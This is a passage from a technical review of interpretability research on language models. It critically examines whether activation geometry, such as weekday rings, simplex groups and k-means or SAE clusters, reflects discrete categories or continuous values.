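Levinson regards the difference between five and zero as the central result, but three random groups are too few for a reliable comparison. If five of the 16 groups had passed by chance, all three random groups would still have failed 29% of the time. The random groups were also mostly larger, with 51, 47 and 17 latents. The p-values for the successful groups, some below 10⁻¹⁵, are less reliable than they look because they assume the 50 tokens are independent, when the tokens' probabilities come from the same contexts.

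The test near the corners also can't distinguish a mixture from three separate categories. Suppose every activation lies at one of three equally common corners, each corner has its own latent, and a token's log-probability is −4, −3 or −2 depending on the corner. The coordinates identify all three corners, so they explain 100% of the variance in log-probability. A single latent can only separate its own corner from the other two, so the best one explains 75%. The group would therefore pass the test even though no activation is a mixture.

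Levinson considers the interior test more informative, because a latent specialised for one corner should do worse there. But a simplex with three corners gives two independent numbers, while each competing model has only one. Any two-dimensional variable that affects the output could therefore pass the test, whether or not it has corners. It would be fairer to compare the coordinates with the best pair of latents, or with the first two principal components of the same partial activations. If the coordinates did no better than the principal components, there would be no reason to treat the corners as special.

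The improvements were moderate. For 512_181, the average R² rose from 0.539 to 0.612 near the corners and from 0.160 to 0.235 in the interior. Levinson notes that this group has 26 latents and may combine several overlapping distinctions instead of representing one mixture. The results make the groups reasonable candidates for further study, but they don't establish that Gemma tracks probabilities over discrete states.

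### Steering towards a corner

Levinson also steered activations towards a chosen corner and had a language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. This test required at least two corners in a group to have sufficiently recognisable descriptions, which ruled out four of the five groups that had passed the predictive test.

The scores of the random groups overlapped with those of most real groups. Only 768_596, at 0.419, scored higher than all three random groups, whose maximum was 0.358. Each score is the best result from several steering methods and strengths, which raises the scores of real and random groups alike.

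Group 768_596 is also the only one with positive results from both prediction and steering. Levinson labelled its corners as third-person, first-person and second-person text. The judge recognised the second-person corner with an accuracy of only 0.069, although 78% of the examples near any corner were near this one. Levinson suggests that this corner represents a common default state. Steering worked mainly between the other two corners, and in the interior the coordinates predicted the output worse than the best single latent did.

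At each corner, a single latent accounted for at least 97% of the group's activity. Automatic descriptions associate these latents with programming, charitable organisations and conversational phrases, which don't obviously correspond to grammatical person. If the three latents are mostly active one at a time, that would explain the success near the corners and the failure in the interior at least as well as a belief that moves through a triangle.

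## Weekdays in language models: a ring or seven separate states

The days of the week are easier to study than Levinson's groups in Gemma, because we know in advance which seven values to expect and in what order. In several language models, the activations for the seven days lie around a ring in calendar order. If the ring represents time, a point between Monday and Tuesday should mean something, such as late on Monday. The model may instead have seven separate states, in which case the points between them mean nothing and the ring is just a curve that researchers drew through the seven days. The two accounts predict different activations for inputs that ought to fall between two days, and different responses in later layers when someone places an activation there.

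### Finding the ring

Engels and colleagues found the ring by clustering the directions of SAE latents instead of activations. An SAE tends to cover a circle with many latents, and neighbouring ones point in similar directions, so the researchers sorted the GPT-2 latents into 1,000 groups by the similarity of their directions. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and scored each resulting cloud of points for irreducibility, which means that the cloud doesn't split into simpler features. The weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

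A high rank is weak evidence for or against gaps between the points. One part of the score measures the share of points that lie close to a single line. The definition implies a share of about 22% for an evenly filled ring and 29% for seven tight clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon, so both would count as fairly irreducible.

The ring also affects some models' answers. Mistral-7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and Llama-3-8B answered 29. Engels and colleagues replaced an activation's position on the ring with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the ring, but it solved only 8 of the 49 problems, about the number expected from guessing.

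They also moved activations to positions all over the disc, and the model's most likely answer depended mainly on the angle. They recorded only that answer and not its probability, so the result can't show whether the model represents weekdays as a ring or as seven separate states.

In their plots, the days formed seven clumps with nothing in between. To test whether activations could fall between the clumps, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrases moved the activations slightly towards Sunday and the late ones slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring might represent continuous time.

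### Curves through seven points

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two. They assume that the model represents each value by its own direction, which changes continuously with the value. An interval of values then becomes a curve, a circle becomes a closed loop, and a set of seven values becomes seven points.

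They also assume that the cosine similarity of two nearby values depends only on the distance d between them, as g(d²), where g decreases from 1. Two vectors of length one with cosine c lie √(2 − 2c) apart, and for small d the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d². The distance between the two vectors is therefore about

√(−2g′(0)) · d.

Adding up many small steps shows that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances between the values, however much the curve bends. Modell and colleagues tested this on colours, years and dates. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century fitted an evenly spaced timeline poorly, but fitted a scale that spaces recent years further apart, with a correlation of 0.99. For weekdays, they showed only that the ring bends into a third dimension. We can't use their theory to determine whether the ring is continuous, because that depends on whether the underlying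 feature is a set of seven names or a position in the week.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) treated the ring as a continuous curve. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. They then drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order, and a second one through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. The distances between days along the first curve had a correlation of 0.99 with those along the second.

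This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the order in which both curves visit the days. If neighbouring days are equally spaced along each curve, every distance is one, two or three steps on both, and the correlation is exactly 1. Seven unrelated words would therefore also give a correlation of 1 if their averages were all equally far apart (a regular simplex). Straight-line distances are more informative, because they would all be equal in that case, and they still had a correlation of 0.89 with distances along the output curve. Gupta and colleagues also found that, of the 360 possible closed routes through the seven averages, the shortest follows the calendar. The cyclic order is therefore real, but all of these figures describe only the seven averages.

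Wurgaft and colleagues also steered activations through 50 points along the curve from one day to another. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability passed smoothly to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. They also searched for activations that would produce each point on the output curve. The resulting path followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

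However, smooth transitions don't require a continuous feature. The same method also gave smooth, ordered transitions on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words whose arrangement the model had picked up from the prompt, even though nothing lies between neighbouring words on that grid. This is probably because layer 28 of 32 is close to the output, where changes in an activation translate fairly directly into changes in word scores. Moving steadily from one answer to the next then shifts the probabilities smoothly, whether or not the points in between mean anything.

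### Measuring sensitivity

Steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers to process the change. If the model has separate states, small departures from a state should have little effect on later layers, while changes near the border with the next state should have a large one. Janiak and colleagues found stable regions of this kind between pairs of prompts. They also mapped two-dimensional slices through three activations of the trained OLMo-7B, where the regions appeared as patches of nearly constant output.

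The Jacobian measures this sensitivity at a single point. It is a matrix J whose entry Jᵢⱼ says how fast the i-th number of a later activation changes when we change the j-th number of an earlier one. Its Frobenius norm,

‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²),

summarises the response to small pushes in all directions. In GPT-2 Large, Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the Jacobian norms of the MLPs spiked where the output jumped from one plateau to the next. They also varied the layer at which they changed the activation while keeping the number of layers up to the measurement fixed, and plateaus appeared both early and late in the model.

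Low sensitivity may also indicate that an activation resembles those the model normally produces. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues built artificial activations from SAE latents and found that they lacked the plateaus that surround real activations. But the cause of plateaus is still unclear, and Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably indicate a natural activation.

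### Seven minima at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues drew the same kind of curve through the weekdays but steered at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and changed the activation a of the weekday token to

x = a + σ(u) − c,

where c is the average activation for the day in the sentence and σ(u) is a point on the curve. They moved σ(u) around the curve in equal steps and recorded the output and the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence. Both changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, so one trip around the ring produced seven steps. The contrast grew over successive layers. When they steered at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly.

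The main experiment did not use arithmetic questions because these push the model to answer with one of the seven day names. Those names account for 74% of the next-token probability after such a question, but only 2% at the end of the sentences used in the experiment.

They then computed the Jacobian across the disc enclosed by the curve and some way beyond it. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, extending outwards like spokes. The table shows how many times more sensitive the later activation was halfway between days than at the days.

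| Model | All directions | Along the ring | A random direction off the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 1.00 |

The contrast is large only along the ring, and it is weak in GPT-2 XL. A small contrast over all directions is unsurprising because most directions in an activation are unrelated to weekdays.

Part of the effect comes from the names of the days, because steering strongly changes their scores even when they are very unlikely to be the next word. When Gupta and colleagues excluded these names from the output, the overall response was much smaller, but seven peaks remained. The words whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekdays, and their output vectors were no more similar to weekday vectors than those of random words were.

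Gupta and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions. Steering the weekday in the question at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering at the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth change. The two experiments differ in both layer and token, and neither can be changed alone, because steering the weekday token no longer affected the answer by layer 22 and steering at the answer position had no effect before layer 18. Steering at layer 28 therefore alters an answer that the model has largely worked out, so the smooth change is little evidence of how the model represents the day in the question.

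The seven minima may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the plateaus belong to seven words rather than seven states of a concept. At layer 2, the activation of a weekday token probably still reflects mainly which word was in the input, and no input contains a word between "Monday" and "Tuesday". Drawing a curve through seven unrelated nouns would help to check this. If it produced equally clear minima, the result would not be specific to the ring.

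The result may also depend on the choice of curve. Gupta and colleagues used the same type as Wurgaft and colleagues to make the results comparable, but a different path from Monday to Tuesday might avoid the sensitive region. Searching for the least sensitive path between neighbouring days would remove this dependence.

### Time of day and uncertainty

Besides measuring the model's sensitivity to artificial activations, Gupta and colleagues looked for ordinary sentences whose activations fall between the days. They started with the shift that Engels and colleagues had seen, combining 22 clock times with each day in sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." If the ring represented time, the activations for these sentences should cover most of the gap between neighbouring days, reaching up to about 25° on either side of a day's average.

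The largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Early times moved the activations towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found. But phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. The model represented clock time mainly along another direction, at 88° to the plane of the weekdays.

They then tested whether the small shift affects what the model predicts, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Steering the weekday token up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). If the ring represented time, steering halfway should have changed the prediction by many hours.

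For comparison, they took the difference between activations for late and early times and removed the part that runs along the ring. Steering by the same distance in this direction moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, while a random direction had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of time of day that lies off the ring.

Points between days could also represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." and varied how strongly each favoured one of the days. If the model represented an even split as the average of the two days, as in the belief triangles of the previous section, the activation would lie at the midpoint between them. On a regular heptagon, this midpoint is closer to the centre than the days themselves by 10%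 for neighbouring days, 38% for days two apart and 78% for days three apart.

The activations moved 21–27% towards the centre but stayed near the spoke of one of the two days. When the wording favoured the other day, most lay near that day's spoke instead. This fits neither movement around the ring nor an average of two corners.

The activations align only loosely with the spokes. They lay about 0.2 days from the nearest spoke, compared with an average of 0.25 days for points scattered evenly around the ring. The evidence is clearer for days two or three apart, where the activations formed two clusters. Neighbouring days matter most for whether the ring is continuous, but their spokes were too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly. The wording "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" also describes an irregular schedule more than uncertainty, although prompts that stated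 odds or percentages gave the same pattern.

### Clusters hidden by context

Natural text could fill the gaps in ways researchers don't anticipate. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 passages from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a weekday, and recorded the layer 28 activation of the last token. They used a third of the passages to find the plane of the ring and studied the rest.

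In this plane, the activations for each day were widely scattered, with a root-mean-square distance from the day's centre of 0.65 times the ring's radius. The centres of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter is equal in both directions of the plane, neighbouring days are just under 2 standard deviations apart, and two equal normal groups that close together show no dip in density between them. A direct search for gaps would probably have found none, and we might have concluded that the activations form a continuum.

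Much of the scatter came from the preceding text, which moved all seven days together. To remove this shared shift, Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of every passage with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average of the seven activations for that passage from each one. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 radii, so the shared shift accounted for about 87% of its variance. If the distance between the centres stays the same, neighbouring days are now about 5.5σ apart, with a wide gap between them.

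Movement around the ring would still be visible after subtracting the average. If a passage moved every day a little towards the next one, the seven activations would rotate about their centre and their average would stay the same. Gupta and colleagues found that different contexts left the orientation largely unchanged. Averaging a word's activations over many prompts can make overlapping groups look separate, but their method keeps each activation as an individual point, so any scatter that depends on the day remains.

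The seven clusters partly result from swapping in exactly seven words, just as seven widely spaced temperatures would probably give seven clusters. It is more informative that thousands of different contexts did not move the days into the gaps between them.

K-means and HDBSCAN receive only the sum of the day and its context, so both can miss categories that are clearly separate once we remove the shift that the context gives every day. Removing it requires knowing which words are alternatives to one another, so the method can test proposed categories but not discover unknown ones. It also works best when the sentence makes sense with each alternative, which is usually true of weekdays but not of nouns and verbs.

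### How language statistics produce a ring

A ring can arise even if the model doesn't represent a time between two days. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces such shapes to how often words occur together. For months, this depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February occur together about as often as June and July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry.

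For evenly spaced words in a cycle, PCA turns this symmetry into pairs of waves. Along the two components of one pair, the positions of word x out of n are proportional to

cos(2πkx/n) and sin(2πkx/n),

where k is the number of times the wave repeats around the cycle. The pair with k = 1 draws a circle. It usually has the largest variance, because similarity falls steadily with distance. The faster waves bend the circle into further dimensions, which could explain the bending that Modell and colleagues observed.

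If the similarity of two days of the week is 1 for the same day and halves with each day of separation, to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, PCA places the seven days at the corners of a regular heptagon in the first two components, which hold 61% of the variance. If all pairs of different days were equally similar, the seven would form a regular simplex in six dimensions, and no plane would hold more variance than any other. Calendar order therefore distorts the simplex into a ring, even though the calculation includes only the seven words and no points between them.

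The ring can form even without information about how often the names occur together. Karkada and colleagues took word statistics from Wikipedia and removed all information about how often months occur with one another. The months still formed a ring in word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, so a month's position follows from its relationship to them. When the researchers kept only the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the ring did not reappear.

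The result matches the circle that Prieto and colleagues found by applying PCA to raw text, and it adds a reason why a circle for months may be continuous. In Karkada and colleagues' explanatory model, many words have their own position in the year, and together they fill the cycle, so a point between two months could represent something that occurs in text. Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and US states but not weekdays, so we don't know whether enough words are tied to particular parts of the week to fill the weekly cycle.

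### Concepts with values in between

Modell and colleagues found that a text-embedding model from OpenAI arranges the dates of the year around a loop. After they reduced the vectors to a few principal components, distances along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the time between dates. There are about thirty dates between the start of one month and the start of the next, so the positions between those two points on the loop correspond to real inputs. Nobody has shown this for the positions between two weekdays.

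Wurgaft and colleagues also studied a network that predicts the next frame in a video of a car in a valley. The car can be anywhere along the slope, so the training videos include the positions between any two points. The frames the network produces show what its intermediate activations represent. When the researchers steered along a curve fitted to these positions, the car moved smoothly up the hill, whereas steering along a straight line produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car.

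Character counts lie between these cases. Karkada and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gurnee and colleagues on a language model that has to decide when to start a new line. The model represents character counts as positions along a curve and uses those positions to make the decision. Counts are whole numbers, but there are many of them and an error of one often makes little difference, so it would be reasonable for the model to treat the curve as continuous.

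Gupta and colleagues suggest colour for future tests. Previous steering experiments found that the model's outputs change gradually between colours. If later layers also treat colour as continuous, steering in early layers should not produce sensitivity minima at "blue" and "green" with a ridge between them. If these minima do appear, they would be evidence of separate words rather than separate states of the concept, and the seven minima at the weekdays would have to be interpreted the same way.

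## Clusters as a dictionary of features in language models

Gupta and colleagues knew in advance which seven weekdays to look for. Researchers who want an inventory of everything a layer represents have no such list, so some cluster a large sample of activations and name what the members of each cluster share. The result is a dictionary of features with one entry per cluster, and people or language models can usually name most entries. Pieces of a continuous range can be just as easy to name, so it matters whether these studies measured anything that would distinguish discrete categories from such pieces.

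### Latent concepts in BERT

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered activations from BERT, an early transformer made by Google. They collected about 210,000 word occurrences from news text, leaving out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. They used Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering that repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to J, the quantity k-means minimises. After the elbow and silhouette criteria gave unreliable results, they chose 1,000 clusters per layer to avoid very large and very small clusters.

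Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer and judged 243 of them (87%) meaningful. One cluster contained places in Germany, and another contained decimal numbers used as percentages. The percentage cluster's sibling, the cluster it would merge with next, contained decimal numbers used for sums of money. The annotators also judged that 142 of 187 clusters (76%) would still be meaningful after merging with their siblings. Since most clusters stay meaningful when merged, we can't use these judgments to determine whether percentages and sums of money are two categories or one.

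Only 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech, meaning that at least 90% of their words had the same tag. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the tags into nine broad classes, the share rose to 50%. They conclude that BERT has learned groupings of its own that don't follow linguists' finer distinctions. But clusters that cut across standard categories could also be arbitrary pieces of a continuous range. The annotators weren't shown any decoy clusters, so we don't know how often they would have found a meaning in an arbitrary set of neighbouring words.

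### K-means as an SAE with one active latent

A short calculation shows how k-means can be a special case of an SAE. The squared distance from an activation x to the centroid μⱼ is

‖x − μⱼ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·μⱼ + ‖μⱼ‖².

k-means assigns an activation x to the cluster whose centroid μⱼ gives the largest value of x·μⱼ − ½‖μⱼ‖², since the ‖x‖² term in the squared distance is the same for every cluster. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can compute these values in its encoder, with one latent per cluster. If we keep only the largest latent, set it to 1 and use the centroids as the dictionary, the reconstruction is identical to that of k-means. An ordinary SAE is more flexible because several latents can be active at once and each can vary in strength.

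Heimersheim tested how much more variance sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explain than k-means clusters do. He clustered the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M at layers 3 and 4, using about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters to match the dictionary sizes of publicly available SAEs. The clusters explained 72–87% of the variance, similar to basic SAEs, while better SAEs often exceeded 90%. He had first reported figures as high as 90% for the clusters, which only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match, but he corrected them after readers noticed that he had calculated explained variance differently for the clusters than for the SAEs.

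A replication on GPT-2 gave about 87% for 3,072 clusters and 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents. The clusters do well considering how little information they keep. Specifying one of 3,072 clusters takes 11.6 bits, while specifying which 32 of 3,072 latents are active takes about 250 bits, not counting their strengths.

The narrow gap may partly reflect imperfect SAE training. The best SAE with a single active latent should explain at least as much as k-means, because it can use the same centroids and also scale each one. In practice, an SAE needed about four active latents to match k-means on GPT-2, and Heimersheim was puzzled by how poorly some SAEs with 20 active latents did.

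The bound from rate–distortion theory rules out a round Gaussian cloud as the source of these scores, but not an elongated one. Heimersheim mentioned that random data gave similar scores (70–85%), but he had not checked the code and warned readers not to trust the result. A better comparison would use Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations. If k-means also explained 72–87% of the variance in that data, the score would reflect only how unevenly the variance is spread over directions. Heimersheim concluded that his result was not evidence for or against SAEs.

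Conversely, SAEs can be used for clustering. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses very small SAEs, with 5 to 50 latents, to cluster the activations of whole sentences into types of reasoning. The researchers set the number of latents to the number of reasoning mechanisms they expect a model to use. Because they have to choose this number themselves, as with k in k-means, finding that many types is not evidence that the model has that many.

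### From 64 to 2,048 clusters in Qwen2.5-7B

A 2026 experiment applied k-means to layer 20 activations from a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The dataset contained nearly 25 million activations from 50,000 documents. The experimenter subtracted the mean, scaled each activation to length one, and ran k-means with k = 64 on a random sample of one million. The experimenter then split every cluster in two, repeating this for five rounds to produce 2,048 clusters.

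Many of the 64 initial clusters had an obvious label, such as adjectives, place names or biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns split into physical things and social or abstract ones, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. A cluster of verbs did not split meaningfully, and forms such as "is" and "was" ended up on both sides. K-means with k = 2 always returns two clusters, so the noun split doesn't show that there was a gap between physical and abstract nouns.

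In a test of readability, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received two sets of 20 text snippets. One set came from a single cluster, and the other contained one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The model correctly picked the single-cluster set in about 97% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy was 79% when the sets came from the features of an SAE with 65,536 latents. With only 64 clusters, accuracy was already close to its maximum.

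The comparison with the SAE is uneven, as the experimenter acknowledges. Each set contained the 20 best examples of a cluster or feature. With 64 clusters, these were the 20 closest to the centroid out of about 161,000 candidates, or the top 0.01%. The average SAE feature had only about 39 candidates, so its top 20 included about half of them, some probably weak activations, which are often hard to interpret. Even with 2,048 clusters, each cluster would have about 5,000 candidates. Taking the same top fraction for both methods would make the comparison fairer.

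The decoys are also too easy for a test of discreteness. The 20 activations closest to almost any point will have more in common than 20 activations from all over the space. A more informative test would collect the activations closest to the midpoint between two neighbouring centroids. If the judge found these just as coherent, the regions around the centroids would not be special.

The experimenter also replaced the activation of a prompt's last token with one that pointed toward a cluster's centroid, at the same distance from the mean of the data as the original. In one example, the centroid came from a cluster that mostly contained the word "org" in Java import statements. The model normally continued a prompt ending in "import java" with a Java library such as ".io.InputStream", but after the replacement it continued with ".jboss.modules", as if the last word had been "org". In the other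 example, the prompt broke off mid-sentence after "was", and the centroid came from a cluster of full stops at the ends of sentences. After the replacement, the model started a new sentence.

These two examples show that the centroids carry information that later layers use, but they don't test the borders between clusters. An activation close to those of many real occurrences of "org" should have this effect whether or not a gap separates them from other activations. Replacing the activation with that of a single real "org" would show whether the centroid adds anything.

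### Exemplar Partitioning

Exemplar Partitioning, which Rumbelow used to separate the colour pairs, uses a distance threshold instead of a fixed number of clusters. She set the threshold at the p-th percentile of pairwise distances in a sample of activations. The method then processes text until a full batch, usually 16,384 activations, adds no new exemplars (stored examples).

The method never moves an exemplar after storing it. When Rumbelow used running means instead, the means drifted towards the centre of the data, and a few huge regions often contained most of the activations.

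The data determine the number of regions only after the researcher has picked p. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, p = 10 gave 203 regions and p = 1 gave 20,295. Such counts could in principle reveal categories, because if the activations formed N tight groups, the method would return about N regions at every threshold wider than a group and narrower than the gaps between groups. Setting the threshold by percentile hides this pattern, because no pairs have distances in the empty range and the threshold skips over it. Plotting the number of regions against the distance itself would show whether there is a plateau.

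At a fixed threshold, the number of regions also depends on the type of text. At the same layer, computer code filled 42 regions, mathematics 62 and chat 73. Rumbelow suggests that these counts may measure how many distinct regions the model uses for each type of text at that threshold. But a continuous cloud of activations that covers more of the space would also produce more regions.

#### Detecting concepts

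Rumbelow tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as biographical information about a person. For each concept, she used 144 labelled texts to choose the region that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. She then measured that region's AUROC on new texts, which is the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. The average AUROC was 0.937 with 5,796 regions at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. SAE features selected the same way reached 0.911 at best, and probes trained on the labels reached 0.946.

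A classifier that only counted the words in each text reached 0.931, so much of the task doesn't require a model's activations. A text's score is the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the mean of the chosen region. This is a graded measure along one direction, so the test doesn't use the borders between regions. Results on the test stayed between 0.889 and 0.937 as the number of regions rose from 226 to 18,674, so they are little help in determining how many categories there are.

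#### Stability across orderings

Which activation becomes an exemplar depends on the order of the stream. Rumbelow therefore built dictionaries from five different orderings and paired their regions by the cosine similarity of their means. She ranked regions by a score that is higher for those with many members pointing in similar directions. The highest-scoring fifth of regions had an average similarity of 0.80–0.83, compared with 0.59–0.62 for the lowest-scoring fifth.

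Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of around 0.02, so all of these matches are far above chance. But each finished dictionary covers nearly all of the same activations, so regions from different orderings must overlap even if the activations form a continuous cloud. Rumbelow points out that borders drawn through an area of uniform density are arbitrary and will move between runs. To know whether 0.8 is high, we would need to repeat the procedure on a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance and compare the matches.

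#### What one region per token preserves

Rumbelow also tested how well a linear probe can predict properties of a text, such as its topic or language, from the share of its tokens that fall in each region. Probes trained on each text's average activation instead reached an accuracy of 0.959. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the table also shows how much of the improvement over guessing each dictionary preserved.

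| Regions | Accuracy relative to full activations | Share of the improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | 82% | 62% |
| 1,193 | 85% | 69% |
| 5,129 | 89% | 77% |
| 20,295 | 90.5% | 80% |

Accuracy rose steadily as the regions became smaller. Dividing a continuous range into smaller pieces would produce this pattern, because smaller pieces record each token's position more precisely. If the regions had matched the model's real categories at some size, we might expect the gains to stop there, unless smaller regions captured useful variation within the categories.

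With 203 regions, the dictionary explained about half of the variance in the activations. This figure is not directly comparable to Heimersheim's, because the reconstruction also kept each activation's strength in the direction of its region. The same dictionary did badly on RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. It scored 0.05–0.06 for changing the intended attribute. Each token gets only one region, which has to represent all of a city's attributes together, so it is hard to edit one alone.

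### Regions with their own directions

Mixtures of factor analysers, the method behind the overlapping regions of Shafran and colleagues, keep some of the variation that k-means discards. For an activation x in region k, the model assumes

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε,

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions specific to that region, z is the position along them, and ε is noise that is independent in each dimension. Shafran and colleagues placed the initial centres with k-means. They then adjusted the centres, directions and noise together to make a sample of 100 million activations as probable as possible.

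On new text, k-means had 1.3–1.5 times the squared error of a model with the same number of regions and ten local directions. The local directions therefore removed about a quarter to a third of the k-means error, so a substantial part of the spread within clusters is structured.

Shafran and colleagues measured how often neighbouring regions belong to one broader topic by having a language model compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. For 61% of the regions, at least one neighbour had the same theme, and for 20%, all three did. Comparing each region with three distant ones as well would show how often the model finds a shared theme by chance.

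They also steered the models by moving activations towards the centre of a region. The resulting text usually matched the region's description better than text steered with an SAE feature matched that feature's description. Steering worked about equally well for all three numbers of regions, so its success is no better than readability at showing how many categories there are.

Some of the other results can be obtained without regions. In one set of tests, researchers replaced the part of an activation that a method had linked to a variable, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. For the country, language and continent of a city, a single factor analyser covering all activations did as well as the mixture. The mixture was much better at isolating which option a model would choose in a multiple-choice question. Its accuracy in Gemma-2-2B was 80%, compared with 35% for the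 single analyser. Using only the centres of the regions gave 39%, so this task requires both the regions and their local directions. Separate groups of activations could explain this, but so could one continuous curved surface, because the directions along a curved surface change from place to place.

Shafran and colleagues also found the mixture's components more interpretable than those of SAEs, with 96% of the reconstruction coming from interpretable parts compared with 29%, but the two figures come from different tests. For the SAEs, a language model checked whether existing descriptions of the active features fitted the text. For the local part of the mixture, people judged whether the nearest activations in the region shared a concept that distant ones lacked. A group of nearby points on a continuum would often pass the second test.

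### Random dictionaries and untrained networks

None of these studies tested how readable a dictionary would be if it had learned little or nothing about the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran this test on SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping parts of them random during training. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The partly random SAEs also scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, when a probe predicted a concept from a single latent, and 0.73, compared with 0.72, on the RAVEL benchmark.

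In the version that generally came closest to the trained SAEs, each dictionary direction started out random but could move during training as long as its cosine with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. In thousands of dimensions, this still allows a direction to have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, since 0.8 times the starting point plus 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it meets the condition. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for one type of SAE, and another type scored 0.57–0.62 on RAVEL.

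Even those RAVEL scores are about twice the 0.28–0.29 that Rumbelow's 203 regions scored overall at the same layer. Much of an SAE's advantage on this test may therefore come from its large dictionary with many active latents, and less from learning the right directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore explain 71% of the variance while missing most of the features, so Heimersheim's 72–87% can't establish that clusters correspond to features.

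A similar control for clustering would skip k-means and use randomly chosen activations as centroids. Rumbelow's exemplars come close to this, since each is the first activation encountered in its part of the space. On AxBench they still achieved an AUROC of 0.83–0.91, depending on the threshold. A useful dictionary entry therefore doesn't have to lie at the centre of a cluster.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model described each latent and then used the description to predict which tokens activated it. In the largest model, these predictions scored about the same for trained and random weights, but in small models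 they scored higher for the trained versions.

Another control suggests why random networks produce readable latents. Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random input vector each time it occurred, so the input no longer identified the word. The scores fell almost to chance. A network with random weights receives the same input vector for every occurrence of a word, and its activations preserve enough of that information for an SAE to recover the word. The readable groups come from the vocabulary, which is already discrete before the network processes it.

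One measurement that did separate trained from untrained networks was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues recorded. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties, whereas latents in untrained networks remained specific to one or a few tokens.

Clusters should also be checked against an untrained network. In such a network, the 20 activations closest to a centroid would often belong to the same word, and a judge could easily tell them from 20 unrelated snippets. The 97% accuracy for Qwen might therefore require little or no learning. Repeating the test on a randomised copy of the model, using only clusters that contain many different words, would show how much training contributed. The experimenter lists untrained networks among the tests still to be done.

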